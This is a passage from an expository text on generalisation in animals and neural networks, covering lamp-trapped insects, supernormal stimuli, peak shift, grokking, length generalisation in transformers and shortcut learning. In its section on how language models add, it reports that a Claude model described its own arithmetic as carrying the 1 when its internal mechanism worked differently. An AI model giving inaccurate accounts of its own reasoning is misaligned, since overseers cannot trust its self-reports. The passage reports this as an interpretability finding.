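where v is its speed and φ is the angle of bank. Near a lamp, the darters' median bank angle was about 44°. At 2 metres per second, that gives a circle with a radius of about 42 centimetres. As the insect goes round, the lamp stays on the same side, so the insect keeps leaning and keeps turning.

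To test whether this reflex is enough to trap insects, Fabian and colleagues simulated 300 flights with random starting positions and settings. When the simulated insects tilted their backs towards the light, their typical distance from it hardly changed over the last three seconds, whereas insects that ignored the light moved away at a typical speed of 1.85 metres per second.

Observations of insects around lamps count against three explanations for why they gather there. A popular older theory held that insects mistake lamps for the moon and try to steer by them. An insect steering by the moon should keep it on the same side of its body. But when Fabian and colleagues switched between two lamps while insects were circling, 25 of the 37 recordings in which an insect moved to the new lamp showed it circling in the opposite direction. Steering by the moon also fails to explain why insects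 turn upside down above a lamp. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the light, which counts against the idea that they head for it as an escape route. They also gathered around LEDs, which give off very little heat, so warmth cannot be the attraction.

Artificial light disrupted insects' flight much less when it came from the same direction as the sky. Fabian and colleagues stretched a white sheet overhead and shone an ultraviolet tube up at it, so that insects flew beneath a broad, glowing surface. In 85% of these recordings, no insect circled, stalled or turned over, compared with less than 2% for an ultraviolet bulb hanging face down. A typical flight path under the sheet was 1.2 times as long as the straight line between its ends, compared with 3.2 times near a lamp. But when the sheet lay on the ground and the tube lit it from above, insects rolled over and crashed into it.

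The reflex worked for insects flying beneath a bedsheet lit by an ultraviolet tube, which no ancestor had done, because the brightest direction was again up. So the unfamiliarity of artificial light was not enough to cause the failure. An engineer could predict from the reflex that a lamp above an insect would do less harm than one below it. Fabian and colleagues recommend using fewer unshielded lamps that face upwards and reducing reflection from the ground.

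The prediction does not hold for every species. In a small transparent tank lit from below with ultraviolet light, insects from twelve families tipped over and crashed soon after take-off, but fruit flies (*Drosophila*) flew normally. The other flies that crashed over ultraviolet light had no trouble over white LEDs. Three oleander hawkmoths also ignored lamps in the laboratory, although outdoor lamps trap that species. Fabian and colleagues cannot yet explain the exceptions but suggest some insects may depend less on light to sense which way is up.

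They also leave open why insects do not lean towards a low moon or the bright side of a forest edge. An insect that simply turned its back to the brightest point would lean towards both, so the real mechanism must be more complicated. Their study also does not establish how insects reach lamps from far away. In an earlier experiment that they cite, other researchers released 50 moths 85 metres from a light, and only two ended their flight at it, so lamps may mostly trap insects that happen to be passing.

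### Gull chicks and painted sticks

Animals also have to recognise parents, mates and eggs, and it is harder to predict which quantity matters in these cases. A newly hatched herring gull pecks at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot near the tip, and the parent brings up food. In 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck published experiments in which they held models in front of chicks and counted the pecks.

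Gull chicks pecked at a bill without a head about as often as at a whole model, and they also pecked at flat cardboard heads. Models with the red spot drew more pecks. The chicks pecked most at a thin red rod with white bands near the tip, even more than at an accurate three-dimensional head. Tinbergen used the term "supernormal stimulus" for an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural one.

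In 2009 the biologist Carel ten Cate re-examined the best-known part of this research, on the colour of the spot, and pointed out that chicks in the original counts pecked more at a black spot than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed the design of the experiment, in which the chicks had seen the model with the red spot more often than the others and so could have learned that it gave no food. He corrected the figures using a further test, but his later popular accounts gave the corrected result without explaining the correction. Ten Cate and colleagues then repeated the experiment, and when they showed the models equally often, the chicks did peck more at the red spot. Tinbergen was apparently right about the chicks, but the results in many textbooks are not what he first observed.

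A gull chick that responds to a long, thin, red object with strong contrast will find its parent's bill, because hardly anything else in a nest fits that description. Evolution could in principle have added a condition such as "but not if it is redder than a gull's bill", which is like the clause that turns addition into quus. The condition would need extra circuitry and bring the chick no extra food, since redder bills never turned up. Selection therefore did not favor it, and chicks also respond to objects redder than any real bill.

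Supernormal stimuli work on many other animals. Small songbirds that lay pale blue eggs with grey speckles preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy egg with black spots, even when it was so big that they kept sliding off. Males of the silver-washed fritillary, an orange butterfly, chose plain orange paper models over real females. In 1983, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported male Australian beetles trying to mate with brown beer bottles covered in small glass bumps. This mistake is more harmful than a chick's pecking at a rod, which wastes only a little time, because the beetle loses chances to reproduce.

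### Peak shift

Learning can also produce a preference for something outside the range of experience. In 1959, the psychologist Harley Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a disc for food when it was lit with yellowish-green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres. Some of the pigeons also saw the disc at a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560 nanometres, and got no food for pecking it. When he then tested them with a range of wavelengths, the pigeons that had seen only the rewarded light pecked most at about 550 nanometres. Those that had also learned to ignore 560 pecked most at about 540, a colour that had never brought them any food. This effect is called peak shift.

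The usual explanation comes from Kenneth Spence, who proposed in 1937 that training builds up two separate tendencies. The tendency to peck is strongest at the rewarded wavelength, the tendency to hold back is strongest at the unrewarded one, and each gets weaker on either side of its peak. The animal's behaviour depends on the difference between them. The example below uses invented numbers and two bell-shaped curves of the same width.

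| Wavelength (nm) | Tendency to peck | Tendency to hold back | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| 530 | 41 | 8 | 33 |
| 540 | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| 550 | 100 | 48 | 52 |
| 560 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 570 | 41 | 48 | −7 |

The difference between the tendency to peck and the tendency to hold back is larger at 540 nm than at 550 nm, and is largest at about 544 nm. The shift doesn't depend on these exact numbers. The curve for pecking is flat at its top, at 550 nm, so a slightly shorter wavelength hardly reduces the tendency to peck. The other curve is steep there, so the same change reduces the tendency to hold back much more. The peak therefore has to shift away from the unrewarded colour.

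This calculation correctly predicts the direction of the shift but not the strength of the response. In the table, the difference never rises above about 58, whereas a pigeon that had never learned to hold back would reach 100. But Hanson's pigeons that had learned to ignore one colour pecked faster at their new favourite than the other pigeons pecked at 550 nm, so simple subtraction cannot be the full explanation.

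Natural selection might shape inherited preferences in a similar way. If the females of a species are slightly paler than the males, and males waste time by courting other males, selection could leave males most strongly attracted to a shade paler than any real female. This would do no harm until the males encountered something that pale. But the response in the table drops again at shorter wavelengths, to 12 at 520 nm, so peak shift explains only a modest exaggeration. A bird's preference for an egg too large to sit on suggests a response that keeps growing with size, perhaps because a larger object stimulates more of the animal's sense cells.

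Peak shift can sometimes be useful. If the colours that signalled food in Hanson's experiment had varied a little from day to day, 540 nanometres could have been a sensible choice, because it is further from the colour that never signalled food.

### Networks that listen to frogs

If simple mechanisms extend in regular ways, we should be able to predict how an animal will respond to something new from the task its mechanisms were selected for. Steven Phelps and Michael Ryan tried this in 1998 with Central American túngara frogs. Females find mates by approaching their calls, and will also approach a loudspeaker. Phelps and Ryan used a genetic algorithm to evolve small recurrent neural networks that responded to the species' own call but not to noise. They then tested the networks on other sounds, including the calls of related species and reconstructions of calls that ancestral frogs might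 have made.

The networks' responses to these new calls predicted how real females responded. Nobody had selected the networks for this, and the program had no information about females' preferences beyond their own species' call. This suggests that some of a frog's preferences among unfamiliar calls are by-products of recognising the familiar one. Similarly, in the simulated evolution of body patterns, selection on a few targets determined what else the system could produce.

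In 1995, Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford criticised earlier models of this type, which used simple abstract patterns, in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* They doubted that such small networks could represent how animals recognise signals. Phelps and Ryan answered part of this objection by using real calls and comparing the networks' choices with those of real frogs. But a network can match a frog's choices without working like a frog's brain. Phelps and Ryan also had to choose the network's design, the background noise and the method of mutation, and other choices might have produced different preferences.

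In 2000, Phelps and Ryan evolved networks to recognise the same túngara call after exposure to different series of earlier calls. Some networks went through the reconstructed ancestral calls in order, while others went through unrelated series. All of them could recognise the final call, but those with the realistic history were better at predicting how females would respond to new calls. The tuning range of an inherited mechanism includes cases that its owners stopped meeting long ago, and those cases can still affect how it responds to new ones.

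### When something gains from the misfire

In all these examples, the mechanism worked the same way outside its range as inside it. A dragonfly beside a lamp consistently turns its back to the light, and a dog keeps its eyes on a frisbee as it would on prey. The outcome depends on whether what the animal tracks is still linked to what mattered to its ancestors. The dog can still reach the frisbee by tracking its direction, but the dragonfly can't use the direction of a lamp to find which way is up. The same question applies to trained networks that rely on shortcuts.

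Lamps and beer bottles break these connections by accident, but living things can evolve to break them. Reed warblers bring more food when they hear more begging, which normally means that they have more hungry chicks. A single cuckoo chick in their nest sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers, so the adults work harder to feed it. Cuckoos that were better at triggering this response got more food, so selection improved the deception. Dogs have an easier task with frisbees, because selection doesn't shape frisbees to exploit dogs' mistakes.

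## Do neural networks that learn to add learn the rule?

Some networks learn a rule for addition, but it may cover only the kind of sums they trained on. Small transformers have learned a correct method for filling in a finite addition table. Other networks, trained on sums of 3 to 16 digits, have learned to add numbers with thousands of digits or more. In the most reliable of these cases, researchers either built the step repeated for each column into the network or spelled it out in the training data. Standard transformers that see only sums and answers usually fail on longer numbers, and language models seem to add short numbers by quite different methods.

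### A clock with 113 hours

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 12, 9 + 5 is 2. Modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind in *Grokking*. They presented each number as a separate symbol without digits, so nothing in the input showed that 41 comes after 40. The network had to fill in the missing entries from the pattern of the others, a task they compare to solving a Sudoku.

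One network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all its training cases right within 1,000 steps, but got very few of the missing entries right until about step 100,000, and came close to perfect on them only after about a million. Power and colleagues call this delayed success "grokking". Anyone who stopped training at step 10,000 would have seen a network that had only memorised its examples.

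The networks did not always learn to fill in the missing entries. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they still failed after seeing 95% of the table, at least within the training time allowed.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network adds. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113, or about 3,800. After about 10,000 passes through these examples, it also got nearly all of the other 8,900 right. They then examined its weights and found that it turns numbers into angles.

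For a given frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113. Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, and wrapping round takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

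With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. The network relied on five frequencies and added their scores. The table below gives all five equal weight.

| Frequency | Correct answer | Answer 1 too large | Answer 8 too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
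| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too large scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, just short of a full turn. Frequencies 35 and 52 rule out that answer.

When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the others, it did slightly better than the intact network. They also replaced its final scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, and the error on unseen sums fell to about a fifth, so the network was apparently already computing a rougher version of that formula.

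The network also starts to learn the rule long before its test results improve. Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases. The network first memorises answers, then gradually develops the trigonometric circuit, and finally loses the memorised answers in a clean-up phase. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps only during the clean-up.

### Why the rule replaces the table

A common explanation for the clean-up is weight decay, another name for the L2 penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay favours whichever circuit needs smaller weights to give equally confident answers. A circuit that memorises needs more weight for each extra sum, while one that follows the rule already handles the new sum and need not change. Memorising therefore needs less weight when there are very few examples, but more than the rule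 does once the number of examples passes some critical point. The MDL score has the same kind of crossover.

This explains why the rule wins, but to explain the delay we must also assume that the network learns the rule more slowly than it memorises. Varma and colleagues tested this in a simple simulation where two ready-made lookup tables competed, one correct on the test cases and one wrong. Grokking appeared when the correct table was more efficient but slower to learn. When both were equally quick to learn, there was no delay, and when the correct table was less efficient, it never took over.

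Their account also predicts that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if it then trains on fewer examples than the critical size. Varma and colleagues observed this effect, which nobody had reported before, and call it "ungrokking". A network can therefore lose a correct rule even if every example in its new training set agrees with that rule. Near the critical size, they found networks that settled between memorising and following the rule, including one whose accuracy on unseen cases stopped improving at 83%.

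Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. Power and colleagues found that it more than halved the examples needed compared with most other methods, but they did not use it in the million-step run on division. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar penalty.

*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) offers a rival explanation of grokking, based on the overall size of the network's weights. A network can fit its training cases with weights of almost any size above some minimum, but it does well on new cases only if their size is in a middle range. If the weights start too large, the network fits the training cases quickly but improves on new ones only as the weights shrink. Liu and colleagues used this idea to produce grokking in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in networks trained on arithmetic tables.

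Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and suggests that it can occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that the long delay mostly appears on small, artificial datasets and becomes less extreme as the dataset grows. Developers of large language models therefore shouldn't expect a sudden jump after a long wait. The competition between a rule and a memorised table may still occur, but with a less visible delay.

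### The same table under other names

Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is equivalent to adding exponents modulo p − 1. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, after which they repeat. Since 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, their product is 3⁷, which is the same as 3¹, or 3, because the exponents add modulo 6. As Power and colleagues observe, the multiplication and addition tables given to the networks differ only in the names of the symbols, since the networks are given numbers as unrelated symbols.

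According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), researchers who analyzed multiplication didn't find this at first because they broke the network's numbers into the waves that suit addition, and the network seemed to use every frequency. With waves based on exponents, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding exponents. How simple the mechanism looked depended on the language used to describe it, as with green and grue.

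Networks that give the same answers can also work differently inside. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one-layer networks without attention used about n/2 frequencies to add modulo n, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. It also reports that changing the training settings could produce a different circuit.

Within the table, this is the rule for addition. The network found a mechanism much shorter than the table, as the theory of short rules suggests it might. But the unseen sums were chosen at random from the same table as the training sums, so they show only generalisation within range. The network has 113 input symbols and none for 200 or 300, so it can't be tested on 200 + 300 or any other sum outside the table.

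### Why transformers fail on longer numbers

Researchers train a network to add short numbers, given as strings of digits, and then test whether it can add longer ones. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained transformers on binary sums with fewer than 20 digits. Networks with 3 layers and with 60 layers both learned these sums but failed badly on numbers slightly longer than those in training.

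A standard transformer can fit short sums without learning a single step that it can reuse for every column. Each layer has its own weights, any position can draw on any other, and in many designs each position has its own label. So the network may handle the third column in one way and the twelfth in another, and still get every sum in the training set right. If the training numbers never reached 25 digits, the network was never trained to add the 25th column.

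The number of layers is also fixed. When a person adds 1 to 1111 in binary, the carry passes through every column, which takes more steps for longer numbers. A network with three layers can't copy this procedure for arbitrarily long numbers.

In binary addition, a column receives a carry exactly when the nearest column to its right with two equal digits contains two 1s. In 0111 + 0001, the leftmost column has two 0s, the next two columns each have a 0 and a 1, and the last has two 1s. The leftmost column therefore receives a carry, and the sum is 1000. This rule works at any length, and a network that can directly access distant columns might follow it in a few layers. But many other methods also fit the short sums used in training, and training doesn't particularly favor this one.

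Kuo and colleagues tried to make reuse easier with a looped transformer, which passes the digits through the same three layers repeatedly. Some of these networks stayed accurate on much longer numbers, but others with similar scores on short sums collapsed soon after 20 digits. Part of the problem was that a network always trained with one pass per digit can come to depend on that match. Varying the number of passes at random during training made the results more consistent, though too much variation lowered accuracy again. Their main measure favors looped networks because it scores each one at whichever number of passes works best.

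### When short inputs are enough

In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) ask how long the training examples have to be before success on them guarantees success on longer ones. Let f be a transformer that computes the right answers and g the trained one, and suppose they agree on all inputs up to length N. Take a much longer input x. If some short input z makes both networks behave almost as they do on x, then

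f(x) ≈ f(z) ≈ g(z) ≈ g(x)

so the trained network is also nearly right on x. Length generalisation follows whenever short inputs can simulate long ones in this way.

In the simplest networks studied, the output depends mainly on the proportions of the different symbols that the network attends to. If a network attends equally to every symbol, a string of 10,000 symbols, 70% of them a's and the rest b's, has almost the same effect as a string of seven a's and three b's. Short inputs can simulate long ones even better in column addition, because every column of a 50-digit sum repeats a combination of digits and carry that already occurs in two-digit sums.

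The required length N increases with the size of the network's weights, the number of different symbols and the required accuracy. In the main term of one bound, doubling the number of symbols multiplies N by 64, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by 4. These bounds are upper limits, so shorter examples may be enough in practice.

The theorem applies only when f and g are both idealised transformers with one or two layers. In its basic form, it also requires them to agree on every short input, not just on a sample. It does not establish whether training will find such a g.

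Izzo and colleagues build on a conjecture by Zhou and others that transformers extend to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, a programming language modelled on what transformers can do. Huang and others later proved part of it. The conjecture applies the argument from description length, with the network's design determining the language in which length is measured. String copying fits the conjecture. Transformers can learn to copy strings longer than any they trained on if no symbol occurs twice, but fail when symbols repeat, perhaps because the last symbol copied no longer shows where in the string to continue.

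### Showing the network each step

Some networks have a fixed amount of memory however long the input is. These include the LSTM and Mamba, a newer design from a family called state space models. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such network can add numbers of every length by itself if it must read the whole problem before it answers.

Suppose its memory holds 100 bits. It can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, different states when it finishes reading, and its answer depends only on that state. But two 31-digit numbers have about 1.8 × 10³¹ possible sums, so the network must get some of them wrong. Writing out its working doesn't help, because the working depends on the same state. Real networks have far more memory, which only moves the limit to longer numbers. (The small adder evolved under MDL escapes the limit because it receives one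 pair of digits at a time and outputs each digit of the sum as it goes.)

Malach and colleagues therefore gave the networks a tool for reading external memory. A network could place pointers on the written digits, move them one place left or right, and read whatever they pointed to. The training examples were complete worked solutions that imitated long addition on numbers of up to 5 digits. Mamba and the LSTM then perfectly added 1,000-digit numbers, the longest the researchers tried. A transformer with the same training failed on longer numbers. When the researchers took away the written steps or the repeated use of the tool, they saw little or no success beyond the training lengths.

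Other tasks gave mixed results. For each network, the table gives the greatest length at which accuracy was above 5%, and the accuracy there.

| Task, with longest training case | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by one digit, 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 | 100% at 500 | 79% at 20 |
| Multiplying by two digits, 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 | 100% at 100 | 12% at 14 |
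| Tower of Hanoi puzzle, 8 discs | 49% at 12 | 100% at 8 | 100% at 8 |

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a pile of discs between three rods. The number of moves in a solution roughly doubles with every added disc, from 255 for 8 discs to 4,095 for 12.

With the pointer tool, a recurrent network repeats the same kind of step whether the numbers have 5 digits or 1,000. At each step, it works with a digit or two, and perhaps a carry, and selects its next action. A transformer also processes the record of its earlier steps, which gets longer as the sum does, and this probably explains its failure.

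Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) used even fewer examples in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*. Their network moves around a grid of symbols, reading and writing one square at a time. It learned decimal addition from 225 worked examples with numbers of at most 3 digits, and they found no errors up to 2,450 digits, where their computer ran out of memory. The examples showed what the demonstrator wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state, so the network had to learn to remember a carry.

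The researchers in both studies supplied much of the rule. The Neural GPU, from 2015, had the harder task of learning it from sums and answers alone. This network also applies one small step repeatedly across all positions. Papazov and colleagues report that it trained on about 200,000 binary examples of up to 20 digits, and that the best versions could then add random numbers with 2,000 digits. But only a few training runs did this well, and every trained network failed on certain very regular sums with only a few digits.

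Random sums are a weak test because long carries are rare in them. In a random binary sum of 2,000 digits, the longest carry usually passes through only about ten columns. A network that loses a carry after thirty columns would pass almost every random test and still fail on 1111…1 + 1. Papazov and colleagues therefore also tested numbers made of one repeated digit. They note that no general procedure can decide whether two machines of this kind always give the same output, so their network has been tested but, unlike the evolved adder, not proved correct.

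### One local rule at every position

*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) describes a network with 99 adjustable parameters that trained for 24 seconds on 16-digit binary sums and then, in tests, added million-digit numbers without error. The network updates every column with the same small rule, which can use only that column and its neighbours, and repeats this until nothing changes. After each update, it rounds every value to an exact symbol so that small errors cannot build up.

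Wei tested both random sums and the worst case, 1111…1 + 1:

| Digits | Updates needed, random sum | Updates needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 17 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1,025 |
| 1,000,000 | 22 | 1,000,001 |

The worst case needs one update for each column the carry crosses, plus one more. The network stopped when its columns stopped changing, with no preset number of updates.

This is strong evidence that a network can extend a column rule without losing accuracy, but weak evidence that networks discover such rules. The design made every column use the same rule, and Wei supplied the correct result of each individual update during training. The network only had to learn about as much as the eight rows of a full adder's table. Wei acknowledges that discovering a rule from raw data is harder, and that training from complete sums alone might require more resources.

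Wei goes too far in claiming that any accuracy below 100% proves a network has not learned the rule at all. The flawed Pentium made division errors because five cells in its table were wrong, even though its division procedure was correct. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether a network's errors come from a damaged rule or from the lack of one, so we have to examine its mechanism.

### Can a network train for too long?

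Grokking suggests that long training and weight decay lead to better rules. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for inputs longer than those in training. They trained transformers with 400 million parameters on texts of up to about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and tested them on texts several times as long.

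With weight decay, performance on the longer texts was best after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then got worse. Without it, performance peaked at around 44,000 steps, with a score 55% higher on a set of retrieval tasks. By the end of training, this score had also dropped to almost half its peak. Vasylenko and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the length of the training texts.

Dropout helped, but its position mattered. Dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero during training, so the network can't depend too much on any one of them. Developers usually apply it before the step that rescales a layer's values, which makes the average of those values differ between training and use. Vasylenko and colleagues moved it after the rescaling, then trained SmolLM3, an existing language model, further on texts of about 4,000 tokens. With dropout in the new position,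 the model could find a fact hidden in a text 64 times as long, while versions without dropout failed completely at twice the training length. However, its score at the original length fell from 83.5 to 74.1 on the broader set of retrieval tasks.

These results are compatible with grokking because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. In the modular tables, the unseen sums come from the same source as the training sums, and a memorising circuit needs larger weights as the number of examples grows. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay therefore favours the rule. But on texts of 2,000 tokens, a circuit that works only up to that length does as well as one that works at every length. If it also needs smaller weights, weight decay should favour it, and longer training gives weight decay more time to act. No one has yet shown that this happens inside these networks, but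 it would explain both findings.

Vasylenko and colleagues worked with text, retrieval and copying, not addition. They cite an earlier study in which dropout severely damaged a transformer's ability to add longer numbers, and they attribute the damage to where the dropout was applied. That is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment on addition.

### How language models add

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) traced how several of them answer short arithmetic questions and found that they use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure or a memorised table. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a number or a result within a certain range, and each raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern. No single neuron determines the sum, but together they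 usually give the right answer the highest score. These heuristics already produced most of the correct answers early in training, so the models studied did not seem to switch from one method to another as in grokking.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly structure in three mid-sized models. They could describe the internal representation of a number as a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on several circles. One circle repeats every 10 numbers, so it tracks the last digit. The models appeared to add two numbers by combining their rotations around these circles, much as the small transformer did modulo 113. The two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels of detail, since a neuron that responds to every number ending in 6 could be one small part of a rotation.

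*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum at about 92. Another used something like a table of last digits, in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they gave 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method people write about, rather than the one the researchers had observed.

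This method needs no carry. The possible answers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within 5 of the true sum is enough to choose between them. The table of last digits can also be reused, and the researchers saw the same components active in quite different texts, including a table of astronomical observation times. But the estimate is harder to extend to long numbers. For a 50-digit sum, it would still have to be within 5 of the true value, which is nearly as hard as doing the whole addition.

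Longer numbers pose another problem because a language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, before working out any carry from the right. Baeumel and colleagues (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that the models they tested deal with this by looking just one column ahead. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digit depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units, which are two columns away from the hundreds.

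With two random numbers, looking one column ahead usually works. The next column leaves the carry uncertain only when its digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. With four numbers, the carry into a column can range from 0 to 3, so the next column leaves the carry uncertain whenever its digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9. That happens three times in ten. The models did much worse when adding several numbers at once, as this would predict. A model that writes the columns from right to left does not have to look ahead.

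## When is the simplest rule that fits the wrong one?

The simplest rule that fits is the wrong one when a cue that usually accompanies the right answer is easier to detect than whatever determines that answer. Selection may then keep a shortcut, a simple rule that relies on a correlation that holds within the tuning range but not outside it. A flying insect uses such a rule when it finds "up" by turning its back to the brightest light. Neural networks are prone to shortcuts because they tend to learn simple functions even when training doesn't penalise complexity. This tendency is also one reason they work on new cases, and whether it leads to a shortcut depends partly on how much data a network trains on.

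### The bias before training

A large network has far more weights than training examples, so it can fit the examples in very many ways, most of which give wrong answers on new inputs. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) examines why training rarely ends in one of these bad fits, using a network that reads seven binary digits and answers 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs, so a function's answers can be written as a string of 128 binary digits, one for each input, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions.

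Mingard and colleagues gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how short a standard compression method could make its string of outputs. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, with probability falling roughly exponentially as complexity rose.

How steeply the probability falls matters because complex functions are so numerous. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and a random network is as likely to compute some function with a complexity of 20 bits as some function with a complexity of 100 bits. If the probability halved only with every second bit, the network would be about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times as likely to compute a 100-bit function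 as a 20-bit one.

Other researchers had already found this bias, but they could not change it much, so they could not rule out that some other property of networks explained why networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues used units whose response levels off for large inputs, which let them weaken the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64.

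About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than guessing on the test. The strongly biased network made clearly fewer errors than the weakly biased one when the true function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. The strongly biased network tended to learn a function simpler than the true one, and the weakly biased network tended to learn a more complex one. Even the weakly biased network was about 10²⁵ times as likely to compute one of the simplest functions as an average one, but complex functions outnumber simple ones so heavily that it still overfitted.

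Training seems to add little to this preference. Mingard and colleagues predicted the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks' functions by combining the probabilities from the untrained networks with how well functions of each complexity fit the data. A network's design and initial weights therefore largely determine which of the fitting rules it learns. But all 128 inputs come from one source, so the experiment tests only generalisation within range, not the case where two rules fit the data and the simpler one fails outside that range.

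### Other designs favour other rules

The activation function, which is the operation each unit in a network applies to the sum of its inputs, has a large influence on this bias. ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for better activation functions. Their program drew the function as a line through about 50 points and could move each point up or down. It trained a network with the current function, measured the errors on examples the network had not seen, moved the points to reduce those errors, and started again with a new network.

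ReLU was already close to the best choice for classifying small images. When the search started from ReLU, it ended at a smoother version that looks much like GeLU, which developers already use widely. The search helped much more when the network had to output a number on a scale, such as 7 for a picture of a 7, instead of picking one of ten classes.

It also helped with 16 tables of data. Ordinary networks often do worse on tables than decision trees, which work through a series of yes-or-no questions. On most of these tables, the better networks computed more complex functions, whose output rose and fell more along a straight line between two training examples. This suits a table with a column for the day of the week, because the right answer may change abruptly between Friday and Saturday, whereas two nearly identical pictures usually show the same thing.

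For modular addition, the search produced wave-shaped activation functions. With one of these, a network learned to add modulo 27 about ten times faster than with ReLU and showed almost none of the delay known as grokking. The small transformer that added modulo 113 had to learn its waves from scratch, but a network whose units already produce waves can express the same rule more briefly. How simple a rule is therefore depends on the parts of the network that learns it. Teney and colleagues suggest that developers settled on ReLU by trial and error, largely on pictures, which would explain why it suits pictures so well.

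### Water birds on land

Suppose a network has to sort photographs into water birds and land birds, a task that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020. Most of the water birds in the training photographs have water behind them, and most of the land birds have land. Water is easy to detect because it fills much of the picture with similar colours and textures. Bills, feet and feathers are harder to detect because their size, angle and position vary between photographs.

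If the background matches the bird in 95 of every 100 photographs, a network that tells water birds from land birds only by checking for water will be right about 95% of the time. It will do equally well on new photographs from the same collection, so an ordinary test won't reveal the problem. But it will classify a duck in a field as a land bird. Only the other five photographs in every 100 could have trained it not to rely on the background.

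Researchers noticed such failures before they had a common explanation. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, relied more on texture than on shape. In 2020, Geirhos and others grouped similar cases under the name "shortcut learning". That same year, Harshay Shah and colleagues used artificial datasets to connect these failures with simplicity bias. They argued that too strong a bias makes networks fail in new settings and leaves them open to adversarial attacks, in which someone calculates a tiny change to a picture that causes a mistake.

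A network can completely ignore a harder clue when an easier one also predicts the answer. Teney and colleagues tested this with pictures that each joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph of an object or animal, such as a truck or a frog. During training, both halves indicated the right class. When the researchers then made the digit random, so that only the photograph was informative, an ordinary ReLU network got about 10% right, the same as guessing among ten classes. It had learned to read the digits but had learned nothing useful about the photographs.

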